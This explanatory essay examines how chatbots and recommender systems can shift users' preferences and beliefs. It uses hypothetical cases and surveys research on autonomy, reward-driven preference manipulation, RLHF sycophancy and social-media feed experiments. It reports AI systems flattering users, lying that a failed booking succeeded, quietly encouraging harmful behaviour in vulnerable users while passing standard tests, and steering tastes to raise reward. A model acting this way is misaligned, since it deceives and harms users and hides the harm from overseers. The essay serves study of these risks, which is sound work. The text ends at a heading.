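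This creates a problem for applying Christman's test by showing Ines the log. The log contains what the assistant told her, but not the jobs it never mentioned, such as a daytime post with children that a clinic across the river may have advertised in May. She could study every conversation, feel no alienation, and still be judging her life from an incomplete list of jobs.

Prunkl accepts that nobody could find anything online without filtering, so a preference can be affected by filtering and still be one's own. It seems to matter more whether the options filtered out would have changed the person's mind and whether she could have found them. A chatbot user has an advantage over someone scrolling through a feed, because she can ask about options she hasn't been shown. Ines could have asked about daytime nursing jobs, but she had stopped asking because she believed there weren't any.

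### Does it matter what she now wants?

Defenders of substantive accounts of autonomy object that the tests so far would let a person autonomously want anything at all. Some exclude certain desires, such as a desire to be a slave, while others look at the person's circumstances. In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe someone who grows up in an insular religious community with restricted information and rigid gender roles. She has the money to leave but doesn't want to, because she has absorbed the community's view of what counts as an adequate range of options. Rubel and his co-authors deny that she is fully free, though they warn against drawing conclusions about real believers from an invented case.

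Selling medical equipment isn't demeaning, so an account that looks only at the content of a preference gives no reason to doubt Ines's. Her self-respect is more revealing. She may have found work that she expects to do well, or she may have come to believe that only people who can't do better stay on a ward. The philosopher Paul Benson holds that autonomous people must trust their own ability to make decisions. If Ines no longer feels able to decide anything without opening the app, something is wrong whichever career she picks.

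Critics reply that substantive accounts count people as autonomous only if the theorist finds their way of life acceptable. It is easy to make this mistake about Ines. Imagine a sales manager who talks to an assistant for six months and comes to want to be a nurse. Fewer people would doubt that the wish was his own, though his log could match hers almost line for line, except that the assistant praised his kindness instead of a talent for management. Anyone who doubts Ines but not the sales manager is probably judging the jobs they want rather than how they came to want them.

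In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) proposes two conditions that don't depend on approving of the job. An autonomous person can act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and her decisions fit her wider commitments and plans. Regular hours and better pay are real reasons, so Ines meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on the date, because leaving nursing conflicts with the plans she had in January, but by July staying would conflict with her plans. Graff allows people to revise their plans in response to experience. That seems right, but it means we again need to know what caused the revision. Christman had already warned against relying on coherence alone, since someone could manipulate a person's entire life coherently.

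### What about her new beliefs?

Ines now believes, because of the assistant, that business graduates in her city earn twice what she does, that hospitals will need fewer nurses, and that she has an unusual gift for management. Christman left open whether his model could apply to beliefs. In Colburn's reading, Elster thought that desires should be autonomous, while beliefs should result from sound judgement of the available evidence.

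By this standard, a belief can come entirely from outside and still be properly held, as long as the process that produced it tracked the evidence. Nearly everything Ines knows about drug doses came from lecturers and reference books, and she would be a dangerous nurse if she had insisted on working it out for herself. If the assistant looked up its figure for graduate salaries in a current survey, it probably would have given her a lower figure had salaries been lower. If it was repeating whatever kept her talking, she doesn't hold the belief properly, even if the figure happens to be correct.

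Her belief that she has a gift for management does worst. The evidence for it is one tidy drugs cupboard, which the assistant knew about only from her description. A chatbot that tends to flatter its users would have praised her even if the cupboard had been less tidy.

The assistant can also mislead Ines without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose everything it said about business salaries was accurate, but it never mentioned that pay for specialist nurses had risen just as fast. Ines could check each fact and still form a false picture. To catch this, someone has to look at the evidence the assistant left out.

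Even so, beliefs are easier to examine than preferences, because a colleague could look up the salaries without knowing anything about Ines's inner life. Correcting her beliefs can also reveal something about what she wants. If she loses interest in business when she sees the real figures, her preference was based on a mistake, and we can say so without a theory of the authentic self. If she is just as keen, the money wasn't what kept her interested.

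### Wishes about changing one's mind

Researchers who work on recommender systems face a practical version of the same question. If software changes what its users want, its designers need a way to distinguish the changes users welcome from those they don't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that studying the causes of these changes will not be enough. The system also has to learn people's meta-preferences, the paper's term for higher-order preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on a whole cuisine.

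The most useful meta-preferences for Ines would be wishes about how her preferences may change. In January she could have written a note saying she would reconsider nursing after trying another ward or talking to people who had left, but not because something kept flattering her when she was tired. In July, she or a friend could compare the log with the note. Because she would have written the note before the conversations began, they could not have influenced it, as they may well have influenced her approval in July.

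Such a wish can also make an influence acceptable. If Ines had asked the assistant in January to make her more ambitious, its six months of encouragement would have been at her request. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, accordingly separate permissible preference change from manipulation. Christman (1991) went further, claiming that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he could imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to form that way.

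Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effects might ask users for consent beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though a chronic illness, for instance, can change them. They don't know how easily a recommender could do the same.

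The regress remains, because Ines's note also had a source, perhaps a mother who looked down on salesmen. It is also unclear why a note from January should bind her in July, when she may have learned better ways to make up her mind. Companies have their own reasons to ignore such wishes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of Facebook asking people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and points out that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with some of the answers. But a dated note at least gives Ines's friend something to check, which an appeal to her true self would not.

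### What researchers could observe

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose, plausibly, that a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it. Otherwise, she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. This suggests an experiment in which researchers show Ines the log, explain how the developer tuned the assistant, add the jobs it left out, and see what she does.

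If Ines withdraws her application, that is fairly good evidence that her preference depended on what she didn't know. If she goes ahead, that is weaker evidence that the preference is her own, because, as Christman warned, conditioning can be so strong that people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from. She might also go ahead because she dislikes being told that software steered her, or withdraw because she is embarrassed, so it would be worth asking her again a few months later.

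Researchers could also check whether her interest in business lasts after she stops using the assistant. If it fades within weeks, the conversations were probably sustaining it. If it lasts, she may have made it her own, or the assistant may have influenced her thoroughly enough for it to persist. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. These people made more errors than those who had worked without the system, and they continued to do so in a second task without it. The experiment tested judgement, not preferences, and included only one task without the AI, but the errors did not become authentically theirs just because they persisted.

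A comparison group would show whether the assistant made a difference. Suppose that a random half of 1,000 nurses use the assistant for six months, after which 60 of the users and 40 of the others want to leave nursing for business. The assistant then accounts for a net increase of about 20, but nobody can tell whether Ines would have wanted to leave without it. The comparison also doesn't show whether the change was bad. Ashton and Franklin raise this objection to a proposal to treat the changes people undergo with random recommendations as natural. Some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes.

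For some purposes, we don't need to decide whether Ines's changed preference is still her own. Graff compares online influence to asbestos. We can know that someone put a worker at undue risk without proving that the asbestos caused his cancer, or even that he has cancer. Similarly, a company could be at fault for predictably and avoidably endangering its users' autonomy, even if no particular user can show that she lost any. But the comparison works only if the influence is harmful, and 20 extra nurses wanting to change careers is not in itself a harm.

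A third group of 500 nurses could help with that. They would also use the assistant for six months, but before the final survey the researchers would tell them how it had chosen what to say and what it had left out. If only about 40 of them then wanted to leave, the assistant had been changing nurses' minds in a way that many of them rejected once they understood it. If the number was still about 60, a critic who thought the assistant had manipulated them would need evidence beyond the nurses' own reactions.

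## How can a system learn to change people's preferences without being told to?

If a business school had paid to steer Ines towards its courses, her friends could blame the school. But software can also learn to change what people want without being asked, because the change increases a number the software was built to increase.

Suppose an app shows someone an article, and she either reads it or scrolls past. The developer counts reading as success, so the software adjusts itself to do more of whatever led to reading. Engineers call the measure of success the reward. The software can increase its reward by predicting more accurately what she wants. But each article may slightly change the tastes she brings to the next one, so the software can also increase its reward by showing her things that make her easier to please.

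For this to happen, the software doesn't need any goal concerning her tastes. It only has to repeat whatever was followed by reward.

### Twenty evenings of novels or histories

Suppose a reading app shows Marta one extract every evening, from either a novel or a short history. Her interest in each topic is a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0.6 for novels and 0.2 for histories. Each extract closes a tenth of the gap between her interest in its topic and 1, so the first history raises her interest in histories from 0.2 to 0.28. Her interest in the other topic doesn't change. The app's reward is the time she spends reading. A novel extract earns a reward equal to her current interest in novels, and a history extract, which is longer, earns twice her current interest in histories.

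| Evening | Novels only: earned that evening | Novels only: total | Histories only: earned that evening | Histories only: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 0.70 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 3.36 | 0.95 | 3.45 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 16.49 | 1.78 | 25.95 |

Histories earn less than novels on the first two evenings, and their total doesn't overtake that of novels until the fifth. By the twentieth, they are far ahead. No mixture of the two earns more than histories alone, because each extract makes later ones on the same topic earn more. Software that plans for all twenty evenings will therefore show Marta only histories, and her interest in them will rise to 0.90.

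This is the worse choice when judged by the interests she started with. If her tastes had stayed fixed, twenty novels would have earned 12 and twenty histories 8. More than two-thirds of the 25.95 comes from an interest the app produced.

The example is crude, since Marta never gets bored and never hears about a good novel from her sister. It shows what software would learn to do if people responded as she does, but not whether they do.

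### Which Marta should the app please?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general model of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system takes an action, moves to a new state with some probability, and receives a reward according to a fixed rule. The aim is to find a policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward.

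A fixed rule can't describe Marta, because the same history extract is worth more to her on the twentieth evening than on the first. Carroll and colleagues therefore added a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each value of θ has its own reward rule, and the system's actions can change θ. The model describes each step by the probability

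T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action a, taken in state s with cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. In the reading app, θ is Marta's pair of interests, which starts at (0.6, 0.2), and the action is the choice of extract.

Someone still has to decide which θ should judge the extracts, and the answer can reverse the result.

| Whose interests count | Novels only | Histories only |
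|---|---|---|
| Marta's on each evening | 16.49 | 25.95 |
| Marta's at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Marta's at the end | 19.03 | 36.11 |

Judging each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment sounds fair, since that person is the one living through it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this is roughly what recommender systems do when companies train them for long-term engagement. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first. The first showing scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. By the third showing the total is +100, and the system has gained by converting him.

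Her interests at the end favour histories even more strongly. But each app changes the interests used to judge it, so her later view isn't simply the better understanding of a choice that people often gain in hindsight. The app that shows only novels is judged by a Marta who has come to love novels, and the other app by a Marta who has come to love histories. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

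Only her starting interests favour novels, but an app that always deferred to them would ignore anything she later learned about what she likes. A system that deferred in the same way to Bob would work to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was already one when it first measured his preferences. Deferring to someone's starting preferences can even change those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. An assistant helps him become one, and he then finds that he dislikes the life.

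We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. If topic A were crisps and topic B vegetables, the same twenty rounds could describe a parent teaching a child to like them. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that they could make the influence on Bob look desirable by telling a different story about the same mathematics.

They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. For Marta, the result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means a blank screen, which earns no reward, then showing only novels and showing only histories both pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them. If it means alternating the two topics,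 so that she sees ten of each, both fail. Marta as she was at the start would rate twenty histories below ten of each (8 against 10), and a Marta who had come to love histories would rate twenty novels below ten of each (12 against 24). Only ten of each passes, and that is the same as the system doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues were nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that resolves such conflicts. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, since a friend who recommends books doesn't usually adjust her advice after every page to maximise reading time.

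### Software that looks only one step ahead

The obvious remedy is to stop the software from planning ahead. An app that considered only the current evening's reading would show Marta a novel every time, because a novel earns 0.6 and a history earns 0.4, so histories would never catch up. An app that planned four evenings ahead would also choose novels, but one that planned five evenings ahead would choose histories.

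After twenty evenings, the short-sighted app has still raised Marta's interest in novels from 0.6 to 0.95. It did this by giving her what she already liked, even though its objective did not reward changing her interests.

Optimizing only for the short term can also make matters worse. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site some trust next month, so a system can learn to avoid it only if it takes later effects into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

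It is also hard to be sure that software is short-sighted. Suppose a company runs ten versions of Marta's app, all meant to consider only tonight's reading, but a fault makes one of them show histories. After twenty evenings, the company deletes the versions with the lowest totals and copies the one with the highest, which is the faulty one. The company has selected the version that changed its readers most profitably, even though none of the ten planned ahead.

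*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect with population-based training, a method that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In one test, a learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on the present reward should not cooperate, and without population-based training they almost never did. With it, they often cooperated, especially in large populations. Another common method, Q-learning, led to cooperation in three of five runs without any such selection, because a learner that cooperated regularly kept receiving the benefit of its previous move and crediting it to the present one.

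Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site in which seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. To prevent this, they moved the learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

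### Putting a price on preference shift

Designers could instead accept that a recommender will change its users' preferences and penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this before the system's release. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. Designers can then compare that prediction with how preferences would change under a standard they consider safe. The researchers tried one standard in which preferences never change and another in which they develop as they would if the system showed items at random.

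The researchers tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove these users' tastes into one narrow region. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by the users' starting preferences. They then trained a recommender whose reward gave equal weight to engagement and to both safe standards. Engagement fell to 5.28, while the score based on starting preferences rose to 6.21.

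That seems a good trade-off, but the result depends on how much weight each score gets. If Marta's app added the score by her starting interests to its ordinary reward, histories would get 33.95 and novels 28.49, so it would still show her histories. The designers would have to count her starting interests about 2.4 times as heavily as reading time before the app switched to novels. They couldn't determine by experiment whether they should, because that depends on how much they think her earlier tastes ought to matter.

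Choosing items at random can also change what people like. Ten histories spread over twenty evenings would raise Marta's interest in them from 0.2 to 0.72. Carroll and colleagues called the random standard an approximation to having no recommender, and they didn't want a system that kept people's tastes from changing. Both standards are cautious defaults, and a recommender can violate them by introducing someone to a subject she will love all her life.

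### Why chatbots learn to agree

A chatbot developer typically asks people to compare pairs of replies, trains a reward model to predict which reply they prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot can score well through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

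Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes the problem worse. In their idealised model, the chance that the trained chatbot gives reply y to message x is proportional to

p(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where p is the chance before training, r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose Ines states a mistaken figure for graduate salaries, and the untrained chatbot would agree with her 30% of the time and correct her 70% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing reply 1 point and every correction 0. When β is 1, agreement rises to 54%, and when β is 2, it rises to 76%.

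A chatbot that had agreed only 1% of the time would reach less than 3% when β is 1, so training increases agreement most where the chatbot's replies were already more evenly split between agreeing and correcting. Shapira and colleagues also showed that even if corrections score higher on average, strong enough training can make the chatbot favor flattery when a few flattering replies score extremely high.

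They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example, the penalty would be 1 point. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so a trainer using the penalty has to know when the user is wrong. That is feasible for salary figures but much harder for Ines's belief that she has a gift for management.

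*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people prefer agreeable replies in three collections of human judgements. In one, paid workers picking the more helpful of two replies chose the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among members of the public voting on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. On moral or personal claims that didn't, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

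So human feedback doesn't always teach flattery. The formula suggests that a weak bias could still matter if the training optimizes strongly enough, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on these human judgements.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely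 to catch the problem, since it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

Developers also use language models as judges in training, and well-meant instructions to these judges can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, each under a judge that favoured one of these values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The difference is small, and the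 researchers had picked twenty values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects. But with the selected values, the gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at the tenth step, although the judges' instructions stayed the same.

Sycophancy mostly exploits a wish that people already have, to hear that they are right, rather than changing what they want. In that respect, a flattering chatbot is like the short-sighted app that kept showing novels to Marta. It can succeed without changing Ines, though its praise may change what she believes about herself and then what she wants.

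### What memory adds

Giving a chatbot information about a user can make it agree with that user more often when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, thousands of messages designed to elicit agreement with invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of another person made little difference, so the extra agreement seems to come from information about that specific user.

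Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. A long personal chat raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the chat came from a different person, while an equally long one about maths and science lowered it slightly. The profile also mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message. The people were invented and their profiles were tidy, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often memory causes a real chatbot to mislead its user. In 2025, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

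There are good reasons to want a chatbot that knows its user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on everyone's combined judgements serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the second group gets a chatbot made for the first. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in their existing values or help to manipulate them, but thinks these risks are manageable if every user's chatbot has to respect the same safety limits.

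She also wants systems to keep learning from ratings, edits and engagement so they can follow each person's changing preferences. She thinks the main difficulty is distinguishing lasting preferences from passing ones. But a system that learns continuously from Marta's behaviour also has to distinguish changes that began with Marta from changes the system caused.

### Training on simulated approval

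In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn if its developer trained it directly on users' ratings. They had a small, safety-trained Llama model talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then retrained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

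In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and the user didn't see the error. Honest reports tended to get a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The second setting comes closest to changing what someone wants, but the researchers had arranged for users to enjoy the harmful choice and then give better ratings, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

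The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, it learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. A company that checked only averages could miss the harm, which would fall on the users least able to resist it.

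Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful often helped. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether the trip was booked, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which was harder for that model to detect as harmful.

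Nearly all of this happened within one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten, but the training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. Their results are therefore better evidence that a chatbot can learn to identify vulnerable people than that it can learn to change someone's tastes over months.

### What simulated people leave out

In all these simulations, researchers decided in advance how people would respond. Krueger and colleagues wrote a rule that seeing a topic increases interest in it. In their 2022 experiment, Carroll and colleagues made their simulated users tend to adopt convenient preferences, and chose a setting in which the recommender would gain by changing those preferences. Williams and colleagues told language models to play people who reward bad advice. The simulations show that software can learn to exploit people who respond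 in these ways, but they can't show how many real people do, how far their preferences would move, or whether the change would last.

Carroll and colleagues used simulations because they needed to know users' true preferences to check whether their method had inferred them correctly, and nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. Williams and colleagues, who also used simulations, noted that repeatedly training a possibly harmful chatbot on real users would be costly and might be unethical.

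Simulated people also lack most of what might protect Marta from a change in her preferences or make that change matter. They don't get bored, compare notes with a sister or remember what they used to enjoy, unless a programmer adds it. They have no view of how they came to want something, so a simulation can show that a preference moved from 0.2 to 0.9, but not whether the person would disown the change if she understood it.

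These gaps don't make the results reassuring, because real people may have weaknesses that no researcher thought to include. A company with a billion users can train its software on what they actually do, without a theory of how people change, and the software may find an effect that nobody has described. Prediction models can also make a recommender look better than it is. The one in the 2022 experiment gave the recommender without penalties a combined score of 8.91, when its true score was 6.33.

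### Can designers govern preference change?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that people form their preferences partly by using things, so AI systems will influence preferences whatever their designers intend. They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change that person. They describe preferences as having layers, with passing wants at the surface, then practical goals, then identity and values.

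One of the five limits, inner coherence, restricts how much conflict a system may create between the layers. But if an app fed Marta celebrity gossip until she no longer wished to read something harder, the conflict would end, which would be an improvement by this measure.

Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret what happened when she judges it by her final preferences. By itself, this has the same weakness as scoring the reading app by Marta's final interests.

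Kanwal and Tran address both problems with a third requirement, bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, and limits both how far apart the two can be at any one time and the total of these distances over time. The limits are stronger together than separately because, combined, they would stop an app from wearing down Marta's wish or winning her approval by changing her beyond recognition.

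The formula needs work, though. Kanwal and Tran say that part of it limits the speed of change, but it actually limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. A taste that developed gradually over ten years could exceed that limit as easily as one that appeared in a week. The total also includes the same change more than once. If the baseline is a blank screen and a single history on the first evening moves Marta by 0.08, that 0.08 is added again every evening afterwards, even if the app never shows her another history.

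Another limit is that a system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would rule out giving Ines false salary figures, but it doesn't apply to moral disagreements. The last limit is that a system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. An assistant talking to a tired nurse in February would therefore mention other nursing jobs as well as business.

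Kanwal and Tran also separate what the software does from how its designers arrange the interaction, such as how an app presents options or asks for feedback. This distinction helps assign blame, because people chose those arrangements even if nobody chose a particular article. They think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a currency converter would need much less scrutiny than a companion chatbot.

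Their paper is a sketch and reports no experiments. It leaves how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and what baseline to use as open research questions, but some of these also require value judgments. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and they accept that leaving an addicted person alone is a poor baseline. To apply their limits to Marta's reading app, somebody would have to decide how far a company may shift her interest in histories in twenty evenings, and whether she should have a say.

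## Do recommender systems change what people want and believe?

Marta's reading record shows 31 short histories and no novels since March, which fits at least three explanations. The app may have given her a taste for history. She may already have been losing patience with novels, and the app may have recommended more of what she clicked on. Or her sister may have got her interested in history by talking all spring about a television series on ancient Rome.

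People partly choose what a recommender shows them, because it selects items based on their past choices. What they pick from those items then affects what it shows them next. If people who watch extreme videos also hold extreme views, the videos may have changed their views, or they may have chosen videos that matched views they already held.

### What each method can establish

Some researchers study recommender systems with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that click according to a fixed rule. These accounts let researchers see what a recommender offers to someone who behaves that way. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies of YouTube. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 accounts and argued that the site directed right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and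 colleagues gave their accounts the browsing histories of real people and found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. Neither study could show that a video changed anyone's mind, because automated accounts have no opinions.

Surveying people before and after a period of using a recommender system can show that their preferences changed, but not why. Suppose 30% of a reading app's users prefer history to fiction in January and 40% do in June. A popular television series about Rome that aired in between could account for the whole increase, even if the app's recommendations had no effect.

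Randomly assigning people to different feeds deals with this, because the series then reaches both groups equally. Like the imaginary trial with the nurses, such an experiment measures an average difference and can't show whether Marta herself would have changed anyway. The result also applies only to the feeds compared.

Companies can run such experiments on a scale that few universities could afford. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. An experiment that large allows a very precise estimate of how recommendations affect viewing, but measuring their effect on people's opinions also requires asking people what they think.

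### Early experiments on ratings and moods

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments testing whether a recommender's prediction affects how much people say they like something. In the first two, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings moved towards the system's displayed rating, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The further the researchers shifted the displayed rating, the further people's own ratings moved, roughly in a straight line. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the number they saw.

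This is fairly direct evidence that a recommender can influence a stated preference. But someone who gives a comedy four stars instead of three may not have enjoyed it more, and the experiments don't show whether she would still prefer it a month later. A system that learns from such ratings will also seem more accurate than it is, because its predictions have influenced the ratings used to check them.

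*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook randomly hid some of the posts by users' friends. Some users lost posts containing positive words, and others lost posts containing negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

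People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Reducing negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from the average). Researchers often call an effect ten times that size small, and the experiment could detect this one only because the experiment was so large. It also measured mood indirectly, by counting words, and a person may write more gloomily to match her friends' tone without feeling any worse.

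The experiment became better known for the ethical concerns it raised than for its result. Facebook had treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in an editorial expression of concern that the company did not have to follow the usual federal rules on research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

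### Switching the algorithm off

By 2020, many people feared that social media kept users in filter bubbles, where software shows them mostly what they already agree with. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested several ways of changing users' feeds around that year's US presidential election. Meta could not block publication of the results.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced people's usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties did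 not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For 23,377 users, they compared the ordinary feed with one that ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. The share of posts from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

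The researchers found no measurable effect after up to three months on any of their eight main outcomes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People in the treatment group were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so changing the feed did not reduce their interest in them.

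The same study found that bubbles were less common than critics had feared. The median American user got about half of her Facebook content from like-minded sources, and only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of it from them. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. A third experiment reduced reshared posts, and this didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

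### Making recommendations more one-sided

The Meta experiments reduced like-minded content, partly because increasing it seemed unethical. Liu and colleagues did increase it, on a copy of YouTube they had built. They randomly changed the recommendations and let participants choose what to watch. Making people watch a partisan video would not have answered their question, because many would never have chosen it outside a laboratory.

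In the first three of the four experiments, each person began with a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, and then chose the next from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

The recommendations clearly affected what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Some of this reflects which videos were on offer. The effects on opinions were mostly too small to detect. In one experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

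A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. The researchers showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about the same, and the difference did not affect their opinions. The researchers also found that on YouTube itself, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

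These null results are informative because the surveys could detect persuasion. In other parts of the same experiments, moderates who started with a conservative video sometimes ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. But 23 minutes is short compared with regular YouTube use, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

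### Moving hostile posts up or down

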